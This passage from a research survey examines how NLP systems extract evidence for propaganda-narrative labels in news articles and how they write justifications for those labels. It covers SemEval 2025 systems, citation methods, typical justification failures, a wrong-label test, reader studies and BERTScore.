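The two human annotators' selections agreed with an F1 of only 48 out of 100. Two of the models scored higher, at 55 and 56, against one of the two sets of human annotations. But the models' scores leave out every text for which a model failed to copy the passages properly, and those may have been the harder ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better than people at finding evidence. Jarolím and colleagues also score each model against whichever annotator it matches better, which partly allows for the low human agreement.

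*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) evaluates the passages a model marks separately from the reasons it gives. When o3-mini marked faults in texts that included news, it found few of the words that people had marked, with a recall of 0.13. After the researchers added five examples to the prompt, its written reasons became more like the human ones, but the passages it marked stayed fairly similar. A model's reasons can therefore become more like an annotator's without being based on better evidence.

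In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) show that performance can fall quickly as text gets longer. They tested 14 models on finding the words that express emotion in transcribed speech. The best model reached an F1 of 0.673 on single sentences, but no model exceeded 0.41 on passages of five sentences. Untrained annotators also did worse on the longer passages, averaging 0.297 compared with 0.458 on single sentences. News articles are much longer than five sentences, although the evidence for a narrative may be less subtle than the evidence for an emotion.

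Some models in the same study also picked out a keyword instead of the full expression, for example "disgust" from a whole sentence about the speaker's disgust. On the longer passages, when the models had to copy the text and mark it, Llama 3.3 70B did this in 53.6% of the cases where the correct passage contained such a keyword, and Qwen3 32B did it in 5.7%. A news system that did this might mark only the word "Russophobia" and leave out who is supposed to feel it and what they did.

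### Evidence that is implied or spread across the article

The running example is fairly easy because its author names Russophobia outright. If the author had removed every mention of Russophobia but kept the headline and the list of cancellations, many readers would still conclude that hostility to Russia explains the cancellations, and Piskorski and colleagues count implied claims as narratives. The evidence would then be the headline, which describes the West's attitude, together with the sentence about the musicians, which describes its actions. Neither passage is enough alone, and a retriever that scores each sentence separately cannot detect that the two belong together.

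The models that Saha and colleagues tested also had more trouble with scattered evidence. For the 2009 pages, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 when the relevant text formed one continuous passage and 0.50 when it was in several places. Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Precision also tended to be lower when only a small part of a long page was relevant, as is usual when an article makes its point in two or three sentences.

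For labels with written definitions, a system could search for each part of the definition separately. For "The West is Russophobic", it would look for a hostile act towards Russia or Russians, and then for a passage that attributes the act to prejudice. If it found only the act, it would be clear that evidence was missing before anyone wrote a justification. This approach depends on definitions clear enough to divide into parts, and none of the studies described here tests it on narratives.

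An article may repeat the same claim in ten paragraphs, but an 80-word explanation has room for only one or two of them. SemEval's annotators highlighted every passage that supported the label. A system that chose two good passages would therefore have high precision but low recall against their highlights, and the low recall would not be a fault in this case.

Annotators sometimes have no passage to quote because the label depends on what the article leaves out. Tyagi and colleagues list selective omission among the ways articles promote a narrative. For example, an article can blame the West for the war just by never mentioning the invasion. Annotators cannot cite an outside source for the missing fact, since Stefanovitch and colleagues limit them to the document. The best available evidence may be a passage where the omission is noticeable, such as a history of the war that begins with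 Western sanctions.

A system also needs to be able to return no evidence. In the five-sentence passages that Sampath and colleagues used, about 43% of the sentences were neutral. The models could leave these unmarked, but some still marked emotional evidence in up to half of them. bbStar's procedure always returns the five nearest sentences, however far they are from the label.

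## Writing the justification

Once a system has its evidence passages, a model has to explain how they meet the label's definition. Researchers have worked on a similar problem in automated fact-checking, where the label is a verdict on a claim, such as "half-true".

### From fact-check verdicts to article labels

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, publishes a long report on each claim and ends it with a short summary of the reasons for its verdict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained a model to approximate that summary by selecting four sentences from the rest of the report, which averages 39 sentences. They found four sentences in each training report that shared many word pairs with the human summary, and trained the model to pick sentences like these.

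A justification made of copied sentences contains no invented details, but the sentences may not form an argument. In one summary, PolitiFact rejects the claim that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969, partly because two of the world's largest blowouts took place in the United States a year later. The matching sentence in the report only gives the world ranking of two spills in 1970, so readers would have to work out why that matters.

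Zeng and Gao (2024), in *JustiLM*, object that a new claim has no fact-checking report yet. Their system retrieves evidence from the kind of documents that fact-checkers cite, split into about 958,000 chunks of up to 100 words, and writes the justification from that evidence. It uses fact-checking reports only in training.

A system that explains article labels can find its evidence more easily, because all of it is in one article. But the system has no finished argument to summarise. A good summary of "Killing Russian Culture" might list the cancelled concerts without explaining why they count as evidence for "The West is Russophobic".

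### Prompting with the article and the label

The simplest method is to give a language model the article and its label and ask for an explanation. Piskorski and colleagues did this to create a baseline for the other SemEval teams. They prompted Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, to write a concise text "supporting these narratives" in the article's language, and cut off any output after 80 words.

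That wording is ambiguous. A model could explain why the article received the label "The West is Russophobic", or it could argue that the West really is Russophobic, in which case the system would itself be spreading the narrative. The prompt also lacks a definition of the label, a request for specific evidence, and an option to answer that the label does not fit.

In English, the baseline reached a BERTScore of 0.667 and the winning system 0.750. The baseline may be little better than chance, since random passages from articles scored 0.659 in the test by Guimarães and colleagues, although that test used a different set of articles.

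A more careful prompt takes little extra effort. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) describes one for French and German claims. The model receives the claim, the verdict and evidence extracted in an earlier step. It must use no outside facts, refer clearly to specific pieces of evidence, and address important counter-evidence. Without that last instruction, a model that already has the verdict may leave out evidence against it.

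Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, tested how knowing the verdict helps Llama 3.1 8B write full fact-checking articles from a claim and its sources. With a prompt built around the verdict, the model cited its sources much better than with a plain prompt, but its reasoning hardly came closer to that of professional fact-checkers. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210 and recall from 0.138 to 0.304. Entailment, which here measures whether the article supports the content of the professionals' version, rose only from 0.298 to 0.311.

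### Retrieving passages and looking up definitions

After bbStar's system has retrieved the sentences closest to the label, GPT-4o writes the explanation using a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning about what it needs and taking an action, such as looking something up. Tyagi and colleagues divide their prompt into Thought, Action, Observation and Conclusion, and the model works through three tasks:

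1. Identify the central claims in the retrieved sentences.
2. Find the claims that support the dominant narrative.
3. Find the claims that support the sub-narrative.

In the example, the model first collects mentions of globalists and environmentalists secretly directing events. It then cites the claim that globalists deliberately start fires as evidence for the narrative "Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups". It cites passages that equate sustainability with depopulation as evidence for the sub-narrative that the climate agenda has hidden motives.

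The prompt also includes a table with a definition, examples and distinguishing notes for each narrative and sub-narrative. The team got better results when they put this table in the Action part of the prompt than when they added it as general instructions. They then compared three versions of the system by BERTScore:

| Version | Bulgarian | English | Hindi | Portuguese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
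| ReAct prompt | 0.602 | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.653 | 0.625 |
| With the table of definitions | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.661 | 0.690 | 0.637 |
| With the table and retrieval | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.664 |

In English, the table added 0.011 and retrieval another 0.062. Retrieval also made the larger difference in every other language except Portuguese. The team did not report retrieval without the table, so we cannot tell whether the table still helps once the model has the right sentences.

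The full system's scores match its official results, so the other two rows probably come from the same test articles. If so, GPT-4o with a structured prompt and a table of definitions did worse than a much smaller model with the organisers' plain prompt in every language except Portuguese. Step-by-step prompting did not help by itself on this measure, though it may make explanations easier to follow.

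Definitions help because a model given only a label's name has to guess what the label covers. But words from the table of definitions can end up in the justification. If a developer copied the guidelines' example about banned Tchaikovsky ballets into the table, the model could easily add that ban to its justification for "Killing Russian Culture", because the article also names Tchaikovsky.

A definition can also introduce an error that is harder to notice. The definition of "The West is Russophobic" excludes reactions to Russia's own actions, so a model that follows it closely might write that "Killing Russian Culture" denies any link between the invasion and the cancellations, when the article makes no such denial. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving out the examples, telling the model that the definition is not evidence, and searching the article for the names and key terms in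 the finished justification.

### Training on reference explanations

A team can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. For SemEval, the examples were articles with labels and human-written explanations. In *KyuHyunChoi at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Choi and Na (2025) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, and got the best English score.

Ahmadi and Zeinali (2025), in *WordWiz at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, fine-tuned Phi-3.5 and had it write three explanations of each article. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, using 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A program then kept the explanation with the highest score:

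score = 2 × keyword overlap + length score

The keywords are all the different words in the label. The length score is highest, at 1, for explanations of about 80 words. Here is an illustrative comparison, which assumes that overlap is the share of keywords present and that the length score is the number of words divided by 80:

| Candidate | Keyword overlap | Length score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
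| The article presents Russia as the victim of a West that is Russophobic. | 6/6 | 13/80 | 2.16 |
| The author blames a wave of Russophobia for Carnegie Hall's cancellation of Denis Matsuev's performances and the Munich Philharmonic's break with Valery Gergiev. | 1/6 | 23/80 | 0.62 |

The first candidate wins by a wide margin, although it only restates the label. The second contains the evidence, but its only matching keyword is "the", because "Russophobia" does not match "Russophobic". Ahmadi and Zeinali credit the three-candidate method with part of their success but give no separate figures for it. A better rule would reward candidates for the evidence they cite.

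Another option is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *PATeam at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, used a version called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

L = −log σ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to it. β controls the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical and L is 0.693. For example, with β = 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, L falls to 0.626.

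Sun and colleagues also expanded their training data by having models rewrite and summarise articles. Their system came first in Bulgarian, Russian and Hindi but eighth in English. The ranking does not show how much preference training contributed to these results.

Ahmadi and Zeinali tested preference training separately in English, with human explanations as the preferred answers and the untrained model's outputs as the rejected ones. The explanations' BERTScore fell from 0.748 to 0.724, but they found the new explanations more nuanced. In their example, the earlier model wrote that an article criticises the climate movement for disruption and for targeting cultural heritage sites. After preference training, the model wrote about vandalism, disruption and doubts about the protesters' methods, but no longer mentioned heritage sites. The new explanation gives more reasons but omits a detail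 that would help a reader find the passage behind them.

Martínez-Murillo, Miró Maestre and colleagues (2025), in *GPLSICORTEX at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, gave their model information about the author's intention. GPT-4o-mini first assigned each text one of 13 intentions, such as criticism, praise, threat or sarcasm. The team then fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small model from Google, to write the justification from the article, label and intention. This raised the English score from 0.728 to 0.743. If GPT-4o-mini misjudges the intention, Flan-T5 receives the wrong one with no sign that it may be wrong.

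These are the English scores of the systems described here, along with clujteam's, which used the label's definition:

| Team | Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| KyuHyunChoi | Fine-tuned PEGASUS | 0.750 |
| WordWiz | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5, best of three candidates | 0.746 |
| GPLSICORTEX | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 with intentions | 0.743 |
| clujteam | Fine-tuned SmolLM2 with the definition in the prompt | 0.725 |
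| PATeam | Expanded data, fine-tuning and preference training | 0.724 |
| bbStar | GPT-4o with ReAct, definitions and retrieval | 0.691 |
| Organisers | Plain prompt to Phi-3 | 0.667 |

The top scores are very close. After the competition, Martínez-Murillo and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step alters the model, and their score rose to 0.750, matching the winner's.

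Every fine-tuned system in the table did better than bbStar, but part of the advantage may come from style. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues noticed that Flan-T5 wrote one concise sentence where Llama 3.2 wrote two or three, and Flan-T5 scored higher. The English references are short, so a model that learns to be brief will resemble them more. It will also learn their weaknesses, such as restating the label and leaving out names. Since the references do not cite numbered passages, a model trained on them will not learn to cite them.

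### One model for the label and the explanation

In all the SemEval systems, the label was part of the input. Hasanain and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce the label and then the explanation. They also trained a version that produces only the label, so we can see how adding explanations affected classification. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1, which gives the propagandistic and non-propagandistic classes equal weight.

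| Output | English accuracy | English macro-F1 | Arabic accuracy | Arabic macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.794 | 0.780 |
| Label and explanation | 0.781 | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.760 |

In Arabic, accuracy and macro-F1 both fell slightly. In English, accuracy rose but macro-F1 fell. Most of the English texts are not propagandistic, so the model probably improved on those and got worse at recognising propaganda, the class analysts care about most.

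Atanasova and colleagues had found a small benefit from joint training. Their model's macro-F1 on six verdicts rose from 0.313 to 0.323 when it also learned to select explanatory sentences. The selected sentences overlapped slightly less with the human summaries, but people rated them better for coverage and overall quality. Their model only selected sentences, while Llama had to generate text, so the tasks were quite different. Together, the two studies suggest that adding explanations changes classification scores by only a point or two, in either direction.

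Using one model for both the label and the explanation is convenient, and it avoids having a second model infer why the first assigned a label. But a model generates text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the label cannot have influenced it.

### Attaching citations

A model can cite passages while it writes, or a program can look for matching passages afterwards. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compare these approaches using a framework called FullCite. After each claim in an answer, the model must name a document and quote the passage that supports the claim. They tested three ways of getting the quotation right:

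- The prompt asks for exact quotations, and nothing enforces this.
- The software restricts the model's choice of words during a quotation to text from the document.
- The model quotes freely, and a program then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document the model named.

For the replacement, the program compares two sets of words, A and B, by Jaccard similarity:

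J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The program accepts a match at 0.7 or higher. In an illustrative case, a model misquotes the article "Killing Russian Culture" as saying "became victims of Western Russophobia". The article has the same phrase without "Western", so four of five words match and the similarity is 0.8. The program restores the original wording but doesn't change the claim before the quotation, even if that claim depends on the word "Western", which the corrected quotation no longer contains.

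The next table shows how well the quoted passages matched the reference passages, as F1 scores out of 100. The three datasets contain general questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from experts in many fields (ExpertQA).

| Model and dataset | Prompt only | Restricted while writing | Repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
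| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Repairing quotations afterwards worked best in five of the six cases. The exception, Gemma on BioASQ, deserves some weight because BioASQ is the only one of the three datasets that came with human-marked passages. For the other two, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the reference passages and the researchers reviewed them. Both models tested are small, and larger ones may need fewer repairs.

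Yeginbergen and colleagues also tested a system that writes the whole answer without citations, then searches for supporting sentences. It found more of the reference passages than FullCite on ASQA (F1 of 75.1) and ExpertQA (32.7), but its citations were less similar in meaning to the claims they followed. This approach can add citations to any text, but all of them are post-rationalisations and, as with bbStar's retrieval, the search always returns something.

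Position also affects what models cite. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents. If the same bias holds within a single article, models will tend to cite the opening paragraphs and miss evidence near the end.

Some repairs improve a citation score without adding any evidence. Truong and Tian's program corrects misplaced brackets, which is harmless. It also looks for sources that the article names but never cites, and adds those citations at the end without connecting them to any claim. It lists sources with no usable text in a sentence stating that the system consulted them but could not access them. These additions account for part of the difference between the system's evidence coverage of 0.902 and the competition baseline's 0.329. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they designed these steps to improve the scores and that the program does not check whether the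 sources support the claims.

### A worked example

For a single article, developers can avoid inexact quotations by numbering the sentences and having the model cite the numbers. A program can then show the original sentences beside the justification. This example prompt uses this method for "Killing Russian Culture". Some sentences are shortened here, but the prompt would normally include them in full.

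```
Explain why this article received the label below.
Do not argue for or against the label's claim.

LABEL: Russia is the victim: The West is Russophobic

DEFINITION (a rule for choosing passages, not evidence):
The text attributes a hostile reaction to the West's negative
view of Russia, and not to Russia's actions.

ARTICLE
P1  (headline) ... Russia is absolute evil, and the West is absolute good
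P2  ... says Italian artist Jorit Agoch.
P3  ... Russian people in the West faced ... Russophobia,
    which also swept the arts and sports.
P4  Singers, artists and directors ... crossed out from concert schedules ...
P5  The Munich Philharmonic ... severed all relations with conductor
    Valery Gergiev, and the Carnegie Hall ... cancelled performances
    by the pianist Denis Matsuev.
P6  Even those who are dead ... became victims of Russophobia ...
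P7  How does Russian culture withstand this wave of aggression?

RULES
- Write at most 80 words.
- After each sentence, give the numbers of the passages it rests on.
- Use only facts from the article, and attribute opinions to their source.
- Cover both the hostile reaction and its cause.
- Mention any passage that counts against the label.
- If you cannot find one of the two parts, name the missing part
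  and do not write a justification.
```

A good output would have three sentences:

| Sentence | Passages |
|---|---|
| The author writes that Russians in the West have faced a wave of Russophobia that has also reached the arts. | P3 |
| According to the article, Carnegie Hall cancelled performances by the pianist Denis Matsuev, and the Munich Philharmonic broke with the conductor Valery Gergiev. | P5 |
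| The author adds that even the dead, such as Dostoevsky, became victims of Russophobia, which implies that Matsuev and Gergiev did too. | P5, P6 |

The first sentence gives the cause and the second gives the hostile acts. The third connects them and needs the closest check, because the author never states that Russophobia led Carnegie Hall to cancel. The author implies it with the word "even" in P6, which makes sense only if the living musicians are also victims of Russophobia.

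The headline, P1, would also support the label, but the justification does not need it, or Agoch's similar words in P2.

A program can confirm that every sentence cites a passage that exists, but someone still has to read P5 and P6 to decide whether they support the third sentence. If the article had contained only P4 and P5, the correct output would be a note that the cause is missing, even if the cancelled concerts seemed to fit the label well.

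## How justifications go wrong while sounding right

A small change to a sound justification of "Killing Russian Culture" can make it wrong but no less convincing. This table lists seven failures, each with an example sentence. The example for the omitted passage relies on a hypothetical addition to the article, a quote in which Carnegie Hall says it cancelled Matsuev's performances because of the invasion.

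| Failure | Faulty justification | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | The Munich Philharmonic broke with Gergiev because he refused to condemn the invasion. | A name, number, date or reason that is nowhere in the article |
| Definition presented as content | The author attributes the cancellations to the West's negative view of Russia and not to Russia's actions. | Wording close to the definition, with no passage for part of it (here, "not to Russia's actions") |
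| Speaker's view given as the author's | In the first paragraph, the author says that everyone in the West thinks Russia is absolute evil. | Quotation marks or a verb such as "says" in the passage |
| Claim stronger than its passage | Carnegie Hall has banned Denis Matsuev. | A stronger word than the article's ("banned" for "cancelled performances") |
| Real passage that does not fit | The author shows that the West is Russophobic by reporting that Carnegie Hall cancelled Matsuev's performances. | Someone who read only the passage would not arrive at the label |
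| Contrary passage left out | The author puts the cancellation of Matsuev's performances down to Russophobia. | None in the justification; the reader has to search the article |
| Label restated as its own reason | The article presents Russia as the victim of a Russophobic West. | Someone could write it without reading the article |

### How the failures arise

The author gives no reason for Gergiev's departure. The invented reason may be true, and a model could have learned it from other news reports, but it would count against the label because the definition excludes reactions to Russia's own actions. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects unsupported statements, lists added causes and purposes among the unsupported details that detectors missed. Detectors also missed plausible information attached to the wrong source or person, so they can overlook misattributed views.

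Misattribution does little harm in the running example because the headline makes nearly the same claim as Agoch without attributing it to anyone. It would do much more harm in an article that quotes a minister's complaint about Russophobia and then rebuts it. A justification that presented the minister's view as the author's would reverse the article's meaning, even if it quoted every word accurately.

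Tyagi and colleagues include the label definitions in their prompt. They leave it to future work to test whether the definitions or retrieval introduce biases. A reader who has a label's definition can look for a separate passage that supports each part of it.

A quotation check will not catch a passage that is quoted exactly but does not fit the label. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) gives some idea of how common this problem is in a similar task, where models compared two narratives and extracted the clauses that agree, conflict or appear in only one. Of 300 errors by Gemma-4-31B, 21.7% were clauses on a related topic that did not agree or conflict as required.

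Passages that contradict the label can be left out before the model starts writing. Retrieval by similarity to the label may not select them, and some systems cut off the end of long articles. Siraj, Chandani and colleagues (2025), in *NarrativeNexus at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, put the label before the article and cut the combined text at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. If Carnegie Hall's statement came after that point, their system could not have mentioned it.

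Marginean (2025), in *clujteam at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, gives a clear example of a justification that restates its labels. A model trained without definitions wrote that the article "discusses the climate agenda and its hidden motives", then mentioned powerful groups and their hidden plots, and repeated the hidden motives. Almost all of this comes from the names of two labels, "Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups" and "The climate agenda has hidden motives". With the definition in the prompt, the model made claims that a reader can look for in the article, writing that the author accuses globalists of using the climate agenda to reduce the population and build a one-world government.

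Average BERTScores were close, at 0.712 without definitions and 0.725 with them. For a smaller model, definitions lowered the score from 0.711 to 0.706, although Marginean found the resulting text more meaningful. Piskorski and colleagues suggest predicting an article's narrative from its explanation as a future task. An explanation that only restated the label would make that task easy without providing any evidence.

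### What developers report about errors

The SemEval papers contain little about how often these failures occur. Ahmadi and Zeinali compare the nuance of two explanations of one article but do not check either against the article. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues call their manual analysis shallow and report only on the explanations' length and style. They also treat high BERTScore precision as a sign of accurate output, although it measures similarity to the reference explanation.

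Siraj and colleagues call factual consistency with the article a key challenge. To reduce invented content, they discarded justifications with low confidence scores. They do not report how many they discarded or whether the discarded ones were less accurate than the rest. A model may also be confident about an invented detail, especially one that fits the label well.

*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) surveyed conference papers on text generation and found that most mentions of errors were general or superficial.

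*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) describes a system that writes out its reasoning and then marks propaganda passages, and gives examples of its errors on Indian news. In one text that annotators considered free of propaganda, the system marked a statement that some action was "unlawful" and "not legally correct". Afroz and colleagues attribute such errors to strong words in otherwise factual text. The system also missed a passage that openly ridiculed a promise of citizenship as "just a lollipop and a show-off". Both errors suggest that it relied more on individual words than on what the writer was doing with them.

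### Defending a wrong label

A justification for a wrong label can contain accurate quotes, correct attributions and no exaggeration, and so avoid most of the failures in the table.

The base version of Llama 3.1, for example, assigned the wrong label to the sentence about the half-billion-dollar bond, and its explanation treated the anecdote as an attempt to persuade. After Hasanain and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it produced the correct label, "not propagandistic", and its explanation described the sentence as a straightforward statement without manipulative language.

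The explanation for the wrong label at least identifies the sentence as an anecdote, so it is more specific than the fine-tuned model's reason, which would suit almost any sentence with the same label. A more skilful defence of the wrong label could have cited the speaker's words "every single person" as exaggeration. Specific detail makes a justification easier to check, but does not show that the label is right.

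Explanations that support a wrong label are common even after fine-tuning. On the English test set, the fine-tuned model produced about 200 of them, compared with nearly 400 from the base model.

### Support-contra asymmetry

If explanations of wrong labels differed noticeably from those of correct labels, readers or software could use the difference as a warning. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for such a difference in the words that explanations mention.

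Patil had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label and explain 7,458 news items from AG News, 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology. The news labels are World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. DeepSeek was right for 84.7% of the news items, 96.5% of the reviews and 96.9% of the descriptions.

To find out which words in a text matter for its label, Patil trained two kinds of simple classifier, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Both add up a contribution from each word or two-word phrase:

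contribution of f = TFIDF(f, x) × β(c, f)

TFIDF is high when the word f is frequent in the text x but rare in other texts, and β is the weight that the classifier has learned for that word and the category c. Words with a positive contribution support the category and words with a negative one oppose it. Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side and measured what share of them DeepSeek's explanation mentioned. These are the average shares with the SVM:

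| Dataset | Supporting words, correct label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, correct label | Opposing words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.542 | 0.413 | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| IMDB | 0.282 | 0.188 | 0.112 | 0.205 |
| WikiOntology | 0.516 | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.231 |

When DeepSeek's label was wrong, its explanation mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. Patil calls this pattern support-contra asymmetry and measures it by subtracting the change in opposing words from the change in supporting words. For AG News, that is:

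(0.542 − 0.413) − (0.157 − 0.294) = 0.266

The published estimate of the difference, from repeatedly resampling the data, is 0.265 (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.287). With logistic regression, the averages for AG News give a smaller difference of 0.155. The difference had the same direction in all three datasets, and when Patil used three or seven words instead of five.

The implication for readers depends on which label the "opposing" words count against. Patil variously describes this as the predicted label, the simple classifier's label and the true label. Suppose DeepSeek wrongly labels a business story about a football club selling shares as Sports. If the opposing words count against Sports, the explanation for Sports includes "shares", and an attentive reader could notice the conflict. If they count against Business, the explanation includes "league", as any competent argument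 for Sports would.

Another of Patil's experiments favours the less reassuring interpretation. Patil removed words from the news items and had DeepSeek label them again. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without randomly chosen words and 87.7% without the opposing words. Compared with removing random words, removing the opposing words corrected 270 predictions and made 98 correct ones wrong. If the opposing words had counted against DeepSeek's wrong labels, removing them should have made the errors harder to correct. They more likely counted against the true label, so the explanations of wrong labels cited the words that made those labels look right.

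The difference is also too small to judge a single explanation by. For a news item with five opposing words, the explanation mentions about 0.8 of them on average when the label is correct and 1.5 when it is wrong. Developers could at most use this count to choose articles for a person to review. The count would probably work less well for narratives, because "Russophobia" appears both in articles that promote the idea and in articles that reject it.

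### The wrong-label test

A more direct test is to give the system a wrong label on purpose and see whether it objects. It requires only some labelled articles and a person to read the output:

1. Choose articles on whose labels several people agree.
2. Pair each article with its correct label and with several wrong ones. Exclude any other label that annotators gave it, since SemEval's classification data allow several per article.
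3. Run the system on every pair with the same prompt, in random order.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which labels are correct record whether each output objects to the label or defends it. Saying that the evidence is missing counts as an objection.
5. Calculate the share of wrong labels that the system objected to, and the share of correct labels that it objected to.

Objections to wrong labels and to correct labels both need to be counted, because a system that rejects every label would catch all the wrong ones. In an illustrative run on 100 articles with one wrong label each, a system that objects to 62 wrong labels and 9 correct ones can tell them apart to some extent, while one that objects to 62 wrong labels and 58 correct ones hardly can. With 100 articles, a result of 62% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between systems could easily be due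 to chance.

The choice of wrong labels matters a lot. Annotators gave "Killing Russian Culture" only one label, so every other label is wrong for it. The defences of the wrong labels are illustrative.

| Wrong label | A possible defence |
|---|---|
| Praise of Russia | The author places today's musicians beside Dostoevsky, Tchaikovsky and Shostakovich, which presents Russia as a great cultural nation. |
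| Discrediting Ukraine | By calling the war a "special operation", the author denies that Ukraine is the victim of an invasion. |
| Climate change is beneficial | None that uses the article |

Almost any system should reject the climate label, so a test of such labels would make a system look better than it is. "Praise of Russia" is much harder to reject because the author clearly values Russian culture. It is best to report results for similar and unrelated labels separately.

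A harder version of the test changes the article and keeps the label. If someone edits "Killing Russian Culture" so that the author blames the cancellations on the invasion, "The West is Russophobic" no longer applies, although most of the text is the same. A system that still produces a justification for the label is probably responding to the topic.

None of the SemEval papers discussed here reports a test like this, and there are reasons to expect poor results. Marginean's prompt presents the label as the article's main narrative and asks for evidence for it, with no option to disagree. The training examples also contain only correct labels. It would help to run the test twice, once with the system's normal prompt and once with explicit permission to reject the label. If the system rejects the label only in the second run, a better prompt may solve the problem. If it rejects the label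 in neither, the developers probably need to train it on examples with wrong labels or use a separate model to check the labels.

### How readers respond

Explanations can help readers notice persuasion they would otherwise miss. Afroz et al. point out that readers may take propaganda for neutral reporting when it agrees with their views, so a label alone may not convince them. Afroz et al. and Hasanain et al. both cite a 2024 user study by Zavolokina et al. in which GPT-4 detected propaganda and explained its decisions, and both say the explanations encouraged critical thinking. Afroz et al. add that the explanations increased trust in automated systems, which helps only when the system is right.

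Controlled studies have also found harms. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were especially persuasive, though less so when they were illogical. A good defence of a wrong label has no logical flaw to make it less persuasive. Warren and colleagues observed that people tended to consult the sources less when they had an explanation. This is especially harmful when a justification leaves out contrary passages, because readers can find those passages only in the article.

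Explanations can help and harm at the same time. Suppose a system labels 1,000 articles, 780 of them correctly, and explanations make analysts more willing to accept its labels.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 624 of 780 | 702 of 780 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 110 of 220 | 66 of 220 |
| Right decisions in total | 734 | 768 |

With explanations, the analysts make more right decisions overall, but they accept 154 wrong labels instead of 110. If researchers reported only the total, they would conclude that explanations help. Reader studies therefore need to deliberately include wrong labels and report the results for them separately.

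Readers can also rate an explanation highly even when the evidence it identifies is poor. Afroz and colleagues had 11 people rate 20 samples of their system's reasoning before and after 25 rounds of refinement. The share of "good" ratings rose from 21% to 85% for relevance to the text and from 15% to 67% for clarity. Yet on test articles, the passages the system marked matched those marked by annotators with an average F1 of only 0.364 at best. The two results are not directly comparable, because the rated samples came from the refinement process, which kept new reasoning only when its passages matched the annotations better. Afroz and colleagues warn that users may trust such explanations too much, and recommend that experts verify them.

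One precaution is to have analysts read the article and the label's definition, then choose a label before they see the system's justification. This takes longer, but it gives them their own judgment to compare with the system's.

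## Comparing a justification with a reference explanation

Judging hundreds of justifications by hand takes a long time, so researchers usually have a program compare each one with the reference explanation for the same article. SemEval ranked its explanation systems with BERTScore, and Kmainasi and colleagues still used it for *ProBel* in August 2026. BERTScore compares the justification with the reference and does not use the article.

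### How BERTScore works

Older measures count the words and phrases that two texts share. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, show the drawback with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a common measure for machine translation, gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", because it repeats more of the words. BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones:

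1. A language model converts each token in both texts into an embedding, or vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "wave" in "a wave of Russophobia" gets a different vector from "wave" in a weather report.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity between every token in the justification and every token in the reference.
3. For each token in the justification, it keeps the similarity to the closest token in the reference. The average is the precision.
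4. For each token in the reference, it keeps the similarity to the closest token in the justification. The average is the recall.
5. It combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1.

With x₁ … xₙ as the vectors of the reference and y₁ … yₘ as those of the justification, the formulas are:

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here is an illustrative calculation with made-up similarities. The reference is "West rejects Russians" and the justification is "Western halls cancel Russians".

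| | West | rejects | Russians | Best match |
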